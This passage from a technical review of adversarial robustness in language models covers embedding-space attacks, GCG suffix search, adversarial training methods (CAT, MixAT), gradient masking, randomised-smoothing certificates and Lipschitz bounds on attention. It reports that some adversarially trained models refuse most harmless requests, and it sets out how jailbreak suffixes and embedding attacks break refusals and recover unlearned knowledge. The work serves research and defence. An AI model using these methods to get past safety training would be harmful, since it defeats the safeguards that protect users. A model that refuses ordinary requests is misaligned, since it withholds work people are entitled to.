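Applying the law to small changes gives implausible results. A classifier with 1,000 classes has about 10 bits of output. If its resistance were 20, an attacker would need only 200 bits to force any label. In a picture with 150,528 values, the attacker could get those bits by choosing 200 values and either leaving each one alone or raising it by one step out of 255. Steps that small have almost no effect, so it is very hard to believe this would work on most pictures. A bit of control has less effect when the change is small, and Fort's formula has no term for that. Repeating the experiments with a limit on how far each vector can move would show how quickly $\kappa$ falls as the limit tightens.

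### Refusals

None of Fort's eight models had safety training, so the attacks had no refusals to overcome. But the attacks were harder than jailbreaks in one respect, because they had to produce an exact string. In a jailbreak, many different replies would count as compliance, and the request itself makes some of them fairly probable.

If the token resistance of 8.3 also held for a chatbot, a 20-token suffix, with its 312 bits, would supply about 38 bits of control over the reply. That is enough to dictate only two or three random tokens, but also enough to produce a reply to which the model had given a probability of one in 200 billion. If safety training had only reduced the chance of compliance to one in a million, a suffix of about 11 tokens would have enough bits to reverse it. On this view, it is unsurprising that short suffixes can work. However, the estimate depends heavily on a number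 from a 70-million-parameter model, and Fort expects adversarial training to change the resistance.

The same arithmetic doesn't easily explain suffixes that work on many requests. In Fort's experiments, a change that had to work for eight unrelated targets had an eighth as much control over each. Spread over 100 unrelated replies, the 38 bits would leave less than half a bit for each, far too little to overturn a firm refusal. A universal suffix must therefore act on something the replies have in common, and the dimension theory doesn't explain what that is.

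## Why are attacks on embeddings easier than attacks on tokens?

In Fort's experiments, an attacker who controlled a vector could dictate about 200 times as much of the output as one who chose a token. Finding the right input is also far quicker with vectors, because gradient descent works on them directly.

### Gradient descent on the input

An attacker who has the model's weights can add one or more free vectors $e$ to the embeddings of a request $x$. They also choose a target $y$, usually a short phrase that agrees to the request, and define the loss

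$$L(e)=-\log p(y\mid x,e),$$

which is low when the model is likely to begin its reply with the target. Everything after the embedding table is continuous, so the attacker can compute how the loss changes with each number in $e$ and repeat the step

$$e\leftarrow e-\eta\,\nabla_e L(e),$$

where $\eta$ is the size of the step. Training a network works the same way, except that training changes the weights and this attack changes the input. All the vectors can move at once, and they don't have to match any token.

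*Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues, 2023) tested a variant of this on the open-weight 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. The model gave the target opening for every request in a standard set of harmful requests, after 8.8 passes on average. A standard GCG run takes tens of thousands of times as many passes.

In February 2024 the same group tested four 7-billion-parameter models (Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues 2024, *Soft Prompt Threats*). When they attacked each request separately, they broke the refusal at some point during the search on at least 99.4% of requests for every model. This measure is lenient because it counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a success, and one success among many tries was enough. When they scored only the first reply that began with the target, the rate could be as low as 68.5%. The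 replies were fluent, but they did not check whether the content was correct.

One vector can make a model output more than a hundred specific tokens, so an attacker could in principle encode the harmful answer in the vector and have the model repeat it. A successful attack would therefore be weak evidence on its own that the model can write such answers itself. Schwinn and colleagues' attack rules out this explanation fairly well, because the target contained only the opening words. The search gave the vector no information about the rest of the answer, so the rest had to come from the weights. A single vector also worked on many requests that weren't used in the search. This is good evidence that safety training leaves the ability to write such replies in place and mainly makes the model less likely to start them.

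### Knowledge that training was supposed to remove

Some developers go further than refusals and try to make a model forget a subject, a process called unlearning. Schwinn and colleagues tested a version of Llama 2 trained to forget the Harry Potter books, using 55 questions with short answers. The original model answered 34.5% correctly and the unlearned one 3.6%. The best embedding attack raised the unlearned model's score to 30.9%, again with a target that did not contain the answer.

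These figures overstate what the attack did. The 3.6% comes from one try per question, while the attack counted as successful if the right answer appeared in any of its replies, including text decoded from the model's middle layers. When only the final layer was counted, the attack's best result was 25.5%, less than the 27.8% recovered by sampling 100 replies per question with no attack. The unlearned model still gave the right answers some probability, and repeated sampling recovered most of them.

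A second test used invented facts, which the model could have learned only from the researchers' own training data. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap in words between the model's answers and the correct ones was 0.28 after one unlearning method and 0.26 after another. Embedding attacks raised the overlap to at least 0.49 in every setting.

### Why the vectors rarely turn into text

To use such a vector against a chatbot that accepts only text, an attacker would have to replace it with a real token, and even the token with the nearest embedding is usually far away. Llama 2 has 32,000 tokens, each with an embedding of 4,096 numbers. If all the embeddings had the same length and pointed in random directions, two of them would typically be about 1.41 lengths apart. An arbitrary vector of the same length as the embeddings would be about 1.36 lengths from the nearest token, almost as far as from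 a typical one. Real embeddings are less random, since related words have similar vectors, but most of the space is still far from any token.

Rounding therefore replaces the optimised vector with a very different one, so far away that the gradient gave no information about its effect. In tests on reasoning models, *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) found that the nearest token is often farther from an optimised vector than the vector can move before the attack stops working.

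If an embedding attack stops working when its vectors are rounded to the nearest tokens, a string of tokens far from those vectors might still have the same effect on the reply. GCG finds effective strings for many requests by keeping to real tokens throughout its search. An embedding attack therefore shows that a network can still produce an output, but not whether any text would make it do so, or whether anyone could find that text.

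### Training against altered embeddings

Developers care whether a model that withstands changes to its embeddings also withstands attacks through text. A model that refused whatever embeddings it received would also refuse every text, because text can produce only some of those embeddings. In practice, developers train against small changes to embeddings, which doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse every text.

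In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (2024), Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues limited each embedding's movement to between 5% and 10% of the typical embedding length. There is usually no other token within that distance, so rounding to the nearest token would restore the original prompt. Their adversarial training method, CAT, finds the permitted change that makes a harmful reply most likely, then adjusts the model's weights to favour a refusal instead. The training data also includes ordinary conversations, which help to keep the model useful. A second version, CAPO, omits these conversations and instead penalises drift from the original model.

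CAT took much less compute than R2D2, an earlier method that trains on GCG suffixes. R2D2 needed 2,565 forward passes and 5 backward passes to make one attacked example, while CAT needed ten of each. Xhonneux and colleagues estimate that R2D2 took at least 299 times as much compute as CAT over a whole training run.

They trained five models with between 2 and 7 billion parameters and tested them on 40 harmful requests. Although training had used no attacks on tokens, the models became much more resistant to GCG. PAIR, an attack in which another language model keeps rewording the request, succeeded on 10% of requests against one CAT model and on 40% against its R2D2 counterpart. Two other CAT models remained highly vulnerable to PAIR. One small model trained with CAPO withstood every attack they tried, though with only 40 requests its true failure rate could be around 7%.

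The altered embeddings were necessary, because the same training without them brought no improvement. Xhonneux and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under embedding attacks and its loss under GCG. This correlation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because their p-value of 0.0075 corresponds to four data points, all from versions of one model.

It is not obvious why training on embedding changes also protects against suffixes, since those changes contain almost no text. Perhaps both shift the network's later computations in similar ways, so that learning to resist one helps with the other. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a theoretical analysis from the same year that explains the benefit through in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from its prompt. The paper also mentions a result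 on how the length of the suffixes used in training affects protection against longer ones.

### Combining vectors with rewording

Dékány, Balauca and colleagues (2025), in *MixAT*, retested CAT with more attacks and compared it with a method of their own. MixAT first rewrites the harmful request persuasively and then alters the embeddings of the rewritten version. Its perturbation set is

$$\{\,x'+\delta:\; x'\in R(x),\ \|\delta\|_2\le\epsilon\,\},$$

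where $R(x)$ is the set of rewordings of the request $x$. The rewording makes a large jump to another real text, and the gradient search then explores the space around it.

The table covers 40 requests, so each request counts for 2.5 percentage points. "Any attack" is the share of requests on which at least one of seven methods, including simply asking, succeeded. The last column shows how many harmless requests the model answered out of 250 in a test for needless refusals.

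| Model | Training | GCG | PAIR | Any attack | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | none | 85.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 12.5% | 55.0% | 67.5% | 50.0% |
| | MixAT | 12.5% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 74.0% |
| Llama3-8B | none | 47.5% | 67.5% | 90.0% | 98.0% |
| | CAT | 7.5% | 70.0% | 82.5% | 48.4% |
| | MixAT | 22.5% | 2.5% | 25.0% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | none | 70.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% | 99.2% |
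| | CAT | 5.0% | 72.5% | 92.5% | 52.4% |
| | MixAT | 5.0% | 7.5% | 15.0% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | none | 70.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| | CAT | 12.5% | 65.0% | 82.5% | 42.0% |
| | MixAT | 7.5% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 47.2% |

CAT protects well against optimised suffixes and poorly against rewording. On Llama3-8B, it cut the success rate of GCG, a suffix attack, from 47.5% to 7.5% but made no real difference to PAIR, which rewords the request. Training the same model only on persuasive rewordings cut PAIR's success rate from 67.5% to 22.5%, but GCG still succeeded 52.5% of the time.

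MixAT's advantage comes partly from rewording a prompt and altering its embeddings together. When Dékány and colleagues trained Llama3-8B on the two changes separately, at least one attack succeeded on 37.5% of requests, compared with 25% for MixAT. They estimate that training Zephyr-7B costs about $11 in computing with MixAT, $20 with CAT and $192 with R2D2.

Both methods make models refuse far too often. MixAT hardly changed scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests (on Llama3-8B, they fell from 60.8% to 59.1%). But Llama3-8B's conversation quality score fell from 73.3 to 55.6 out of 100, and the model refused 60% of the harmless requests. Some of the measured robustness probably comes from models being more likely to refuse anything that looks like a harmful request. Xhonneux and colleagues saw something similar when they chatted with their own models. Whether or not a request was harmful,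 the models refused it when it was phrased as a command, like those in the training data, and answered it when it was phrased as a polite question.

### Natural prompts that training doesn't reach

Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, attribute this failure to the training data. Robust training can fail because the search misses the worst change near a training prompt, or because the training prompts don't represent what people will write. Altering embeddings during training addresses only the first problem. A request put into the past tense or translated into another language can be ordinary text and still be far from every training prompt.

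Hu and colleagues found such prompts with a diffusion language model, which can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt that might have led to a given reply. They tested the results on 100 harmful requests. Against Llama3-8B trained with CAT, GCG succeeded on 4% of requests and the generated prompts on 88%. On Qwen2.5-14B, the figures were 9% and 92%. When they counted a request as a failure if any attack succeeded, a version of MixAT that also trains on GCG suffixes failed on 77% and 75% of requests, compared with 15% and 5% in Dékány and colleagues' tests. The two papers used different requests and judges, but most of the increase comes from adding one new attack.

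Hu and colleagues then trained on the generated prompts while also altering the prompts' embeddings. The share of requests on which at least one attack succeeded fell to 36% for Llama3-8B and 18% for Qwen2.5-14B. With training on the generated prompts alone, an attack that tries many random variations of a prompt still succeeded on 88% of requests to Llama3-8B. The improvement may be smaller against other natural prompts, because the same technique produced both the training data and the hardest test.

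Embedding training has also given disappointing results against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in documents that an assistant reads. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested six versions of it on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The injected instructions succeeded 2.2% to 7.0% of the time, compared with 1.8% after training on fixed text attacks and 98.1% with no defence. One version also cut the model's score on a hard knowledge test from 46.5% to 25.9%. The injection test left little room to improve on 1.8%, and the paper doesn't report how the six versions did against attacks tailored to the model. Its main method trains on text attacks found by search, partly because real attackers in this setting can only supply text.

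### Who is exposed

Anyone who downloads a model's weights can also retrain it to stop refusing, so embedding attacks let attackers do little that they couldn't do already. In their 2024 experiments, Schwinn and colleagues used 130 harmful requests to find a single vector that worked as well on new requests after 30 steps as retraining did after 50, with a quarter of the memory. Developers who release weights can't count on refusals, or on the unlearning methods tested so far, to keep information from a determined user.

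Embedding attacks don't work on a service that accepts only text, because an attacker can't send it a vector. Even if they could, a vector computed on a public model wouldn't work, since each model has its own embeddings.

Image and audio inputs give outside users partial access to a model's embedding space. A model that accepts images converts each one into vectors and processes them alongside the text embeddings. An attacker can adjust pixels to produce vectors that match no token, and Carlini and colleagues broke multimodal models this way. The attacker has less control than with open weights, because the image encoder can't produce every possible vector.

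Many assistants use vector search to look up documents. They compute one vector for the question and one for each document, then retrieve the documents whose vectors are closest. An attacker who plants a document still has to write it in tokens, but the document only has to score well on a continuous measure of similarity and doesn't have to force any particular reply. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) describes attacks that use gradients to choose token swaps until a passage ranks highly for chosen questions. An attacker who can write to the stored index could skip the token swaps and attach any vector to any text.

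## Why did aligned language models look robust to optimised attacks?

In mid-2023, programs that search for adversarial text mostly failed against safety-trained chatbots. Carlini and colleagues suggested that either safety training had made the models robust or the programs were too weak to find adversarial inputs that did exist. The attack success rate alone isn't enough to decide between these explanations. Theories of adversarial examples predict whether such inputs exist, but the success rate also depends on whether the programs can find them.

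### The attacks that failed

Carlini and colleagues tested two attacks, ARCA and GBDA, which use gradients to choose tokens. Each could add up to 30 tokens to a conversation to make the model produce a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. Chat software adds a marker after the user's message to open the model's turn, and the attacker can't change it. The chosen tokens therefore couldn't come directly before the model's output, as they could in earlier tests of ARCA.

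A model with no safety training could look as robust as a safety-trained one if the attack was a little harder to carry out. When the tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time against GPT-2, an older model with no chat or safety training, 61% against LLaMA, which also had no explicit safety training, and 8% against Vicuna, a version of LLaMA trained to avoid toxic replies. GBDA's rates were 16%, 10% and 1%. Both attacks succeeded least often against Vicuna, which suggests that safety training worked. But when the tokens came before the question, ARCA's success rate against LLaMA fell to 2%, lower than its 6% against Vicuna.

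### Test cases with a known solution

To test the attacks themselves, Carlini and colleagues needed problems known to have a solution, so they built some by brute force on GPT-2. They took a short text from Wikipedia, put up to a million different token strings in front of it, and recorded what the model wrote next each time. For example, the model nearly always continues "Barack" with "Obama", but after "The first name [Barack" it may close the bracket instead. They kept texts with rare exceptions like this one and chose the rarest continuation, produced by about one string in a million, as the target.

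Each attack was then given the text and the target and tested on whether it could find any string that worked. The attack could use as many tokens as the brute-force search had used (between 2 and 20), or a multiple of that number.

| Tokens the attack could choose | Brute force | ARCA | GBDA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number as the brute-force search | 100% | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| 2 times as many | 100% | 14.6% | 6.2% |
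| 5 times as many | 100% | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| 10 times as many | 100% | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even with ten times as many tokens, the better attack missed more than two thirds of the solutions. By comparison, if one string in a million works, a million random guesses have a 63% chance of finding one that works.

These cases show that we can learn very little about a model from the failure of ARCA or GBDA. Carlini and colleagues proposed that an attack should at least pass this test before anyone uses it to measure robustness. The cases don't show that any input makes Vicuna produce harmful text, since GPT-2 had no safety training and the targets were harmless.

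### Images instead of text

They also attacked models that accept images. Starting from an image of random pixels, they followed the gradient to make a toxic reply more likely, as in attacks on image classifiers. The attack succeeded every time on every model they tried: Mini GPT-4 (in two versions), LLaVA and LLaMA Adapter. The changes to the pixels were small, and LLaVA needed about a third as much change as the next most vulnerable model.

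Mini GPT-4 converts each image into vectors and passes them to an unmodified copy of Vicuna. At least 92% of the text attacks on Vicuna had failed, but every attack through an image made it produce the toxic phrase.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack might also make an aligned model produce harmful output. Their evidence was that image attacks succeeded and that text attacks failed on problems known to have solutions. This doesn't prove the conjecture, because an image can produce vectors that no text can, and the solvable problems came from a different model.

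### GCG

The better attack appeared about a month later. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced GCG, which searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing to the request. Let $L$ be a loss that is low when such an opening is likely. If $v_a$ is the embedding of the current token at one position in the suffix and $v_b$ is the embedding of a possible replacement, GCG estimates the effect of the swap as

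$$L(v_b)-L(v_a)\approx (v_b-v_a)\cdot\nabla L(v_a).$$

One gradient computation gives this estimate for every token in the vocabulary at every position. GCG then takes a sample of the swaps that look most promising, runs the model to measure the actual loss for each, keeps the best one and repeats.

The attack has to check candidate swaps because its estimate of their effect is a straight-line extrapolation. For a smooth function, the error grows roughly with the square of the distance, so halving a small step halves the predicted change but cuts the error to about a quarter. An attacker working on an image can take tiny steps and recompute the gradient after each one. A token can't be half swapped, and the embeddings of two tokens are usually so far apart that the gradient at one is a poor guide to the loss at the other. If the network were nearly linear over that distance, the estimate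 would identify the best swap without any checking. Goodfellow and colleagues' linear theory may explain why tiny pixel changes add up, but it doesn't apply to replacing whole tokens.

Earlier programs had used the same estimate. HotFlip made the swap with the best predicted effect. AutoPrompt checked several candidates, but only at one position chosen beforehand. GCG considered all positions together. This apparently minor change made a large difference with the same amount of computation.

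Zou and colleagues compared four attacks on two open models with 7 billion parameters. Like GBDA, PEZ works with continuous quantities, and it repeatedly rounds its vectors to real tokens. In the table, "exact string" means the model had to reproduce a given harmful text word for word. "Separate suffixes" means the attack searched for a new suffix for each request. In the last column, the attack used 25 requests to make one suffix, which the researchers then tested on 100 others.

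| Model | Attack | Exact string | Separate suffixes | One suffix, new requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | GBDA | 0% | 4% | 6% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 11% | 3% |
| | AutoPrompt | 25% | 95% | 98% |
| | GCG | 88% | 99% | 98% |
| Llama 2-7B | GBDA | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| | PEZ | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| | AutoPrompt | 3% | 45% | 35% |
| | GCG | 57% | 56% | 84% |

Llama 2 would have looked perfectly robust if tested only with GBDA. GCG confirmed the conjecture for these two models, and some of its suffixes also worked on commercial chatbots they were not optimised for.

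GCG's success rate probably also understates how vulnerable Llama 2 is. GCG succeeded on 56% of requests when it searched for a separate suffix for each one, but a single suffix worked on 84% of new requests from the same benchmark. Working suffixes therefore very likely existed for many of the requests on which the separate searches failed.

Zou and colleagues suggest that nobody had found these attacks earlier because research on adversarial text had focused on fooling classifiers. Text altered to fool a classifier has to keep its original meaning, so fooling one with a string of nonsense proves little. Such strings became useful to attackers only once models could write harmful answers worth extracting.

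### How much the gradient helps

GCG's success could mean that gradients are a good guide to working suffixes, or just that such suffixes are easy to find. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, tested this with a strengthened version of GCG on a Llama 3 model protected by a perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text. Without gradients, the search succeeded on an average of 88.0% of 50 requests over three runs. When it used gradients to choose candidates, the average fell to 42.7%, and individual runs ranged from 4% to 82%.

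The filter may be part of the reason, because gradients are unreliable when a defence includes steps that can't be differentiated. Still, the result suggests that an attacker can improve a suffix one token at a time by trial and error. This is much easier than guessing a complete suffix, so working suffixes could be rare among all possible strings and still be easy to find.

### Gradient masking in image defences

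Something similar had happened in research on images. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence as *masking* its gradients if the local gradient doesn't usefully point towards the nearest adversarial examples. Attacks that follow the gradient then fail, even though the adversarial examples still exist. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect.

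*Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists three ways a defence can mask gradients. The defence may include a step with no usable gradient, add randomness that changes the gradient on every run, or make the gradient too small or too large to use. The problem persists in a recent image defence examined in the 2024 paper. A plot of the defence's loss around a picture showed a surface so spiky that simple gradient descent had little hope of finding an adversarial example. According to the paper, two existing tests would have revealed the problem in the defence's original evaluation.

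Researchers mistook a failed search for a robust model with both image defences and aligned language models, but the searches failed for different reasons. An image defence makes a previously useful gradient unreliable, so an attacker can often find the component responsible and work around it. The early attacks on language models failed even without a defence. The gradients work well for changing embeddings, but an attacker has to choose actual tokens and can't remove the distance between them.

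This also makes masking harder to detect in text. Gradient-based attacks on images should beat attacks that don't use gradients, and it's a warning sign if they don't. But with text, the gradient can be a poor guide even when no defence interferes with it.

### Attacks and certificates

Let $R$ be the share of harmful requests for which no permitted attack works. If an attack succeeds on a share $A$ of the requests, $R$ can't be higher than $1-A$. A *certificate* is a mathematical proof that no permitted attack can succeed on a particular request. If certificates cover a share $C$ of the requests, then

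$$C\le R\le 1-A .$$

Better attacks lower the upper bound on a model's robustness, and better proofs raise the lower bound. A weak attack leaves the upper bound near 100%, which is correct but tells us little about how robust the model is.

Chen and colleagues show how much the upper bound depends on the attacker. They optimised suffixes against an unprotected Llama 3 model and tried them on the same model with various defences. Then they optimised new suffixes against each complete defended system. The table gives the percentage of 50 harmful requests that each system still refused.

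| Defence | Suffixes made without the defence | Suffixes made against the defence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| Perplexity filter | 100% | 0% |
| Example refusals in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Reminder to behave safely | 98% | 0% |
| Optimised safety text in the prompt | 100% | 0% |
| Random token replacement | 100% | 82% |
| Random masking of tokens | 100% | 80% |

The zeros may slightly understate the defences' robustness, because the researchers counted any reply without a stock refusal phrase as a successful attack. Small errors in a test can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. In a shorter version of the search against the perplexity filter, the attack succeeded on 88.0% of requests, but on only 9.3% when the final test split the suffix into different tokens from those used during the search.

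The two defences at the bottom of the table randomly alter the prompt before the model reads it. Chen and colleagues don't believe the 80% and 82% figures. They expect the true robustness to be low because a 20-token suffix is long enough to make a harmful request look safe to a filter, for instance by asking the model to refuse and explain the danger. They think the randomness mainly obstructs the search for an attack, much as random image defences do.

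### What a certificate can prove

Chen and colleagues used *randomised smoothing* to get a lower bound. Their method uses a detector $f$ that outputs 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a safe one. It makes many copies of the prompt $x$, hides each token in each copy with probability $\beta$, and averages the detector's outputs to get a score $g(x)$. It blocks the prompt if the score reaches a threshold $\tau$.

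Now suppose an attacker replaces $d$ tokens to make a new prompt $x'$. In a share $\beta^d$ of the copies, the masking hides every replaced token, so the detector sees what it would have seen with the original prompt. At worst, the attacker fools it on all the other copies, which gives

$$g(x')\ge g(x)-(1-\beta^d).$$

With $\beta=0.1$ and four replaced tokens, $\beta^d$ is one in 10,000. Even if the detector catches every copy of the original prompt, the proof guarantees only that it will catch one in 10,000 copies of the altered prompt. The threshold for blocking a prompt must be lower than that for the guarantee to be useful. Chen and colleagues set it at about one in 22,000 after checking it on ordinary prompts, though they give no independent estimate of how often it would block harmless ones. When they raised it to one in ten, the guarantee covered an average of zero replaced tokens.

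With the low threshold, a detector built on GPT-4o had a guarantee against about two replaced tokens on average, whether the software masked tokens or replaced them at random. In a test designed for suffixes, the guarantee for a Llama 3 detector reached about 6.5 tokens. The proof covers replacements within a padded region at the end of the prompt, but not insertions or deletions, so it doesn't show that the detector withstands every six-token suffix. It also covers only the detector's decision, not what a chatbot would write. Against a 20-token suffix, the proof gives no guarantee and the attack puts an upper bound of about 80% on robustness, so the true figure could be almost anywhere between zero and 80%.

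A better proof couldn't extend the guarantee for ordinary short requests much further. In the researchers' own annotation, changing about three tokens was enough on average to remove the harmful meaning from a request, and a detector should not flag a request that is no longer harmful. Kumar and colleagues' method checks shortened versions of a prompt and can certify a filter against longer suffixes.

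### Robustness evaluation in 2026

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke 12 published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Most of these attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although the original evaluations of most defences had found rates near zero. Many evaluations still use a fixed list of old jailbreaks or run a standard attack without adapting it to the defence.

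Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) accept in *Position* that newer models are generally harder to attack than their predecessors. But they argue that worst-case robustness has barely improved, and that most models still produce harmful text under some attack. Refusing a higher share of typical attacks is useful in practice, but it doesn't rule out a successful attack.

Automated attacks on image classifiers reliably find worse inputs than people can, but skilled people still often do better than programs at attacking language models. An early hint came in 2023, when one of the GCG researchers reworded the requests on which the suffixes had failed against GPT-3.5 and, with 30 seconds for each, got nearly all of them to work. Adversarial training is also harder for language models, because developers can't automatically generate the strongest attacks to train on.

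Commercial models are even harder to evaluate. Outside researchers usually can't see the weights, so they can't compute gradients. The company may also add filters or update the model without announcing it. A low attack success rate could mean that the model is robust, that a filter caught the attacks, or that the search was too weak. The company could repeat the 2023 comparison by attacking its model's embeddings and its text input separately.

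Rando and colleagues recommend studying narrower, precisely defined problems, as image researchers did when they limited the size of pixel changes. For language models, researchers could limit the length of an added prefix. One objection they discuss is that such limits are artificial and researchers should study real attackers, who don't face them. They reply that researchers who can't solve a well-defined problem have little hope of solving a vaguer one, though they concede that even the problem of small pixel changes remains unsolved after a decade.

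## Do smoothness bounds explain why a few added tokens change so much?

A 20-token suffix has enough bits to overturn a refusal, but that doesn't explain how the network turns those tokens into a large effect. The theory that networks are not smooth enough suggests that the output changes so steeply that a small change to the input is enough. Since 2020, researchers have worked out how smooth attention is, which matters because added tokens can affect the rest of the text only through attention.

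### How a Lipschitz constant certifies an image

Written as a formula, the Lipschitz constant of a function $f$ is

$$\text{Lip}(f)=\sup_{x\neq x'}\frac{\|f(x)-f(x')\|}{\|x-x'\|}.$$

Luo (2025), in *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks*, explains how this number yields a certificate for an image classifier. The classifier gives each class a score, and the margin $m(x)$ is the lead of the top class over the runner-up. Because the margin is the difference between two scores, it changes by at most $\sqrt2\,\text{Lip}(f)$ times the distance the input moves. The label therefore stays the same for every change $\delta$ with

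$$\|\delta\|_2<\frac{m(x)}{\sqrt2\,\text{Lip}(f)}.$$

On CIFAR-10, the usual limit of 8/255 per value lets an image move a Euclidean distance of at most 1.74. If the top class leads by 5 points and the network's Lipschitz constant is 2, no permitted change can alter the label.

*The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* (Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih, 2021) notes that finding a network's exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for simple networks, so no known method does it efficiently for large ones. Researchers usually multiply the constants of the individual layers instead. This gives a valid upper limit, but often a very loose one, because it assumes that every layer reaches its worst case at the same time.

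### Attention has no finite constant

In an attention layer, the output at position $i$ is

$$f_i=V\sum_j P_{ij}\,x_j,\qquad P_{ij}=\frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}},\qquad s_{ij}=x_i^\top A^\top x_j .$$

Here $x_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $s_{ij}$ is a score for how much that vector should contribute to the output at position $i$, and the matrices $A$ and $V$ are learned. The exponentials turn the scores into positive weights $P_{ij}$ that add up to one.

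Kim and colleagues proved that this operation has no finite Lipschitz constant if the vectors can be arbitrarily long. They set $x_i$ to zero, which makes all the scores at position $i$ zero and the output a plain average. Moving $x_i$ slightly then shifts weight towards some vectors and away from others, and the output changes faster when the other vectors are more spread out. For example, suppose the vectors are single numbers, $A=V=1$, and the three inputs are 0, $r$ and $-r$. The first output then changes $2r^2/3+1/3$ times as fast as the first input. This rate is 1 for $r=1$, 67 for $r=10$ and 6,667 for $r=100$, so no single constant bounds it for every $r$.

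Most language models rescale each vector to a standard size before an attention layer processes it, so in practice the vectors can't grow without limit. But the rescaling isn't perfectly smooth either. Luo notes that the usual rescaling method becomes arbitrarily steep when the numbers in a vector are nearly equal.

### Attention on vectors of limited length

Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that for $n$ vectors no longer than $R$, the constant of one attention layer is at most

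$$\sqrt3\,\|V\|\sqrt{\|A\|^2R^4(4n+1)+n},$$

where $\|V\|$ and $\|A\|$ are the largest factors by which the matrices can stretch a vector. With $R$ fixed, this grows like $\sqrt n$. Chatbots use masked attention, in which each position reads only itself and earlier positions, and for that the bound has $n+1$ in place of $4n+1$.

Some inputs reach $\sqrt n$ growth, provided that $n$ is no larger than about $e^{2R^2\gamma}$, where $\gamma$ depends on the matrix $A$. In trained BERT and GPT-2, two older language models, $R^2\gamma$ was on the order of 100 to 1,000, so the condition holds for any text that anyone could write.

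A simple case shows where the $\sqrt n$ comes from. Suppose 100 positions all put their whole weight on the same token, and $V$ leaves vectors unchanged. If that token's vector moves by 1, all 100 outputs move by 1, and the total change (the square root of the sum of squares) is 10. But no single output has moved further than the token did. Castin and colleagues' formula for the derivative also implies that if no input vector moves by more than $\epsilon$, no single output moves by more than

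$$\|V\|\,(1+3\|A\|R^2)\,\epsilon,$$

whatever the length of the text. The growth with $n$ reflects how many positions a change can reach. The model chooses its next token from the output at only one position.

On real text the constant grew more slowly. Castin and colleagues ran passages of 2 to 100 tokens from *Alice in Wonderland* and news articles through the models and measured how steep the attention layers were at each input. The steepness grew roughly like $n^{1/4}$ in BERT and in a GPT-2 with random weights. In the trained GPT-2 it could grow faster than $\sqrt n$, apparently because longer passages also produced vectors with larger norms, which raises $R$. Castin and colleagues conclude that growth on real data is at least $n^{1/4}$.

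These growth rates can't explain the effect of a suffix. Adding a 20-token suffix to a 100-token prompt raises $\sqrt n$ by about 10% and $n^{1/4}$ by about 5%.

The provable limits on a whole language model's Lipschitz constant are enormous at ordinary accuracy. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (2025) describes language models whose constant stayed below a known limit throughout training. A model with 145 million parameters and a limit of 10 reached 21% accuracy on internet text. Matching an ordinary model's 39.4% required raising the limit to $10^{264}$. The true constant is probably far smaller, but a certificate has to use the proven limit, and dividing the margin by $10^{264}$ leaves a guarantee too small to be useful.

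### Adding tokens is not a small movement

All these bounds apply to two sequences of the same length whose vectors differ by some distance. A suffix adds positions, so there is no such distance to measure.

To compare prompts of equal length, we can suppose that the original prompt already ends in 20 filler tokens, which the attacker replaces. But this moves the embeddings a long way, since random embeddings are typically about 1.41 vector lengths apart. If $\|A\|R^2$ is 100, about the lowest value that fits BERT and GPT-2, the smoothness bound allows this replacement to move a single attention output by about $420\,\|V\|R$. Because that output is a weighted average, it can never move by more than $2\,\|V\|R$. The smoothness bound is therefore about 200 times weaker than a limit that follows from averaging alone.

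Luo recommends measuring changes to text by Levenshtein distance, the fewest characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one string into another. The size of a suffix is then its length in characters. Luo describes LipsLev, a method that trains text classifiers whose class scores each change by at most one point per edit. An edit can therefore narrow the top class's lead by at most two points, so 20 edits cannot change the label if the lead is more than 40 points. However, LipsLev works for convolutional classifiers, an older design without attention.

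It isn't clear that a language model should be smooth in this sense. Adding the word "not" takes only four character edits, counting the space, but should often reverse the answer. *A Mathematical Theory of Attention* (2020) uses smoothness to explain why language models make mistakes with negation. If attention turns a sentence and its negation into nearly the same vectors, the classifier that reads those vectors can't tell the sentences apart.

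### One token among a hundred

Added tokens get their influence from the attention weights. Suppose a position reads $n$ tokens that all have a score of zero, and an attacker adds one token with a score of $s$. The weight of the new token is

$$\frac{e^s}{n+e^s}.$$

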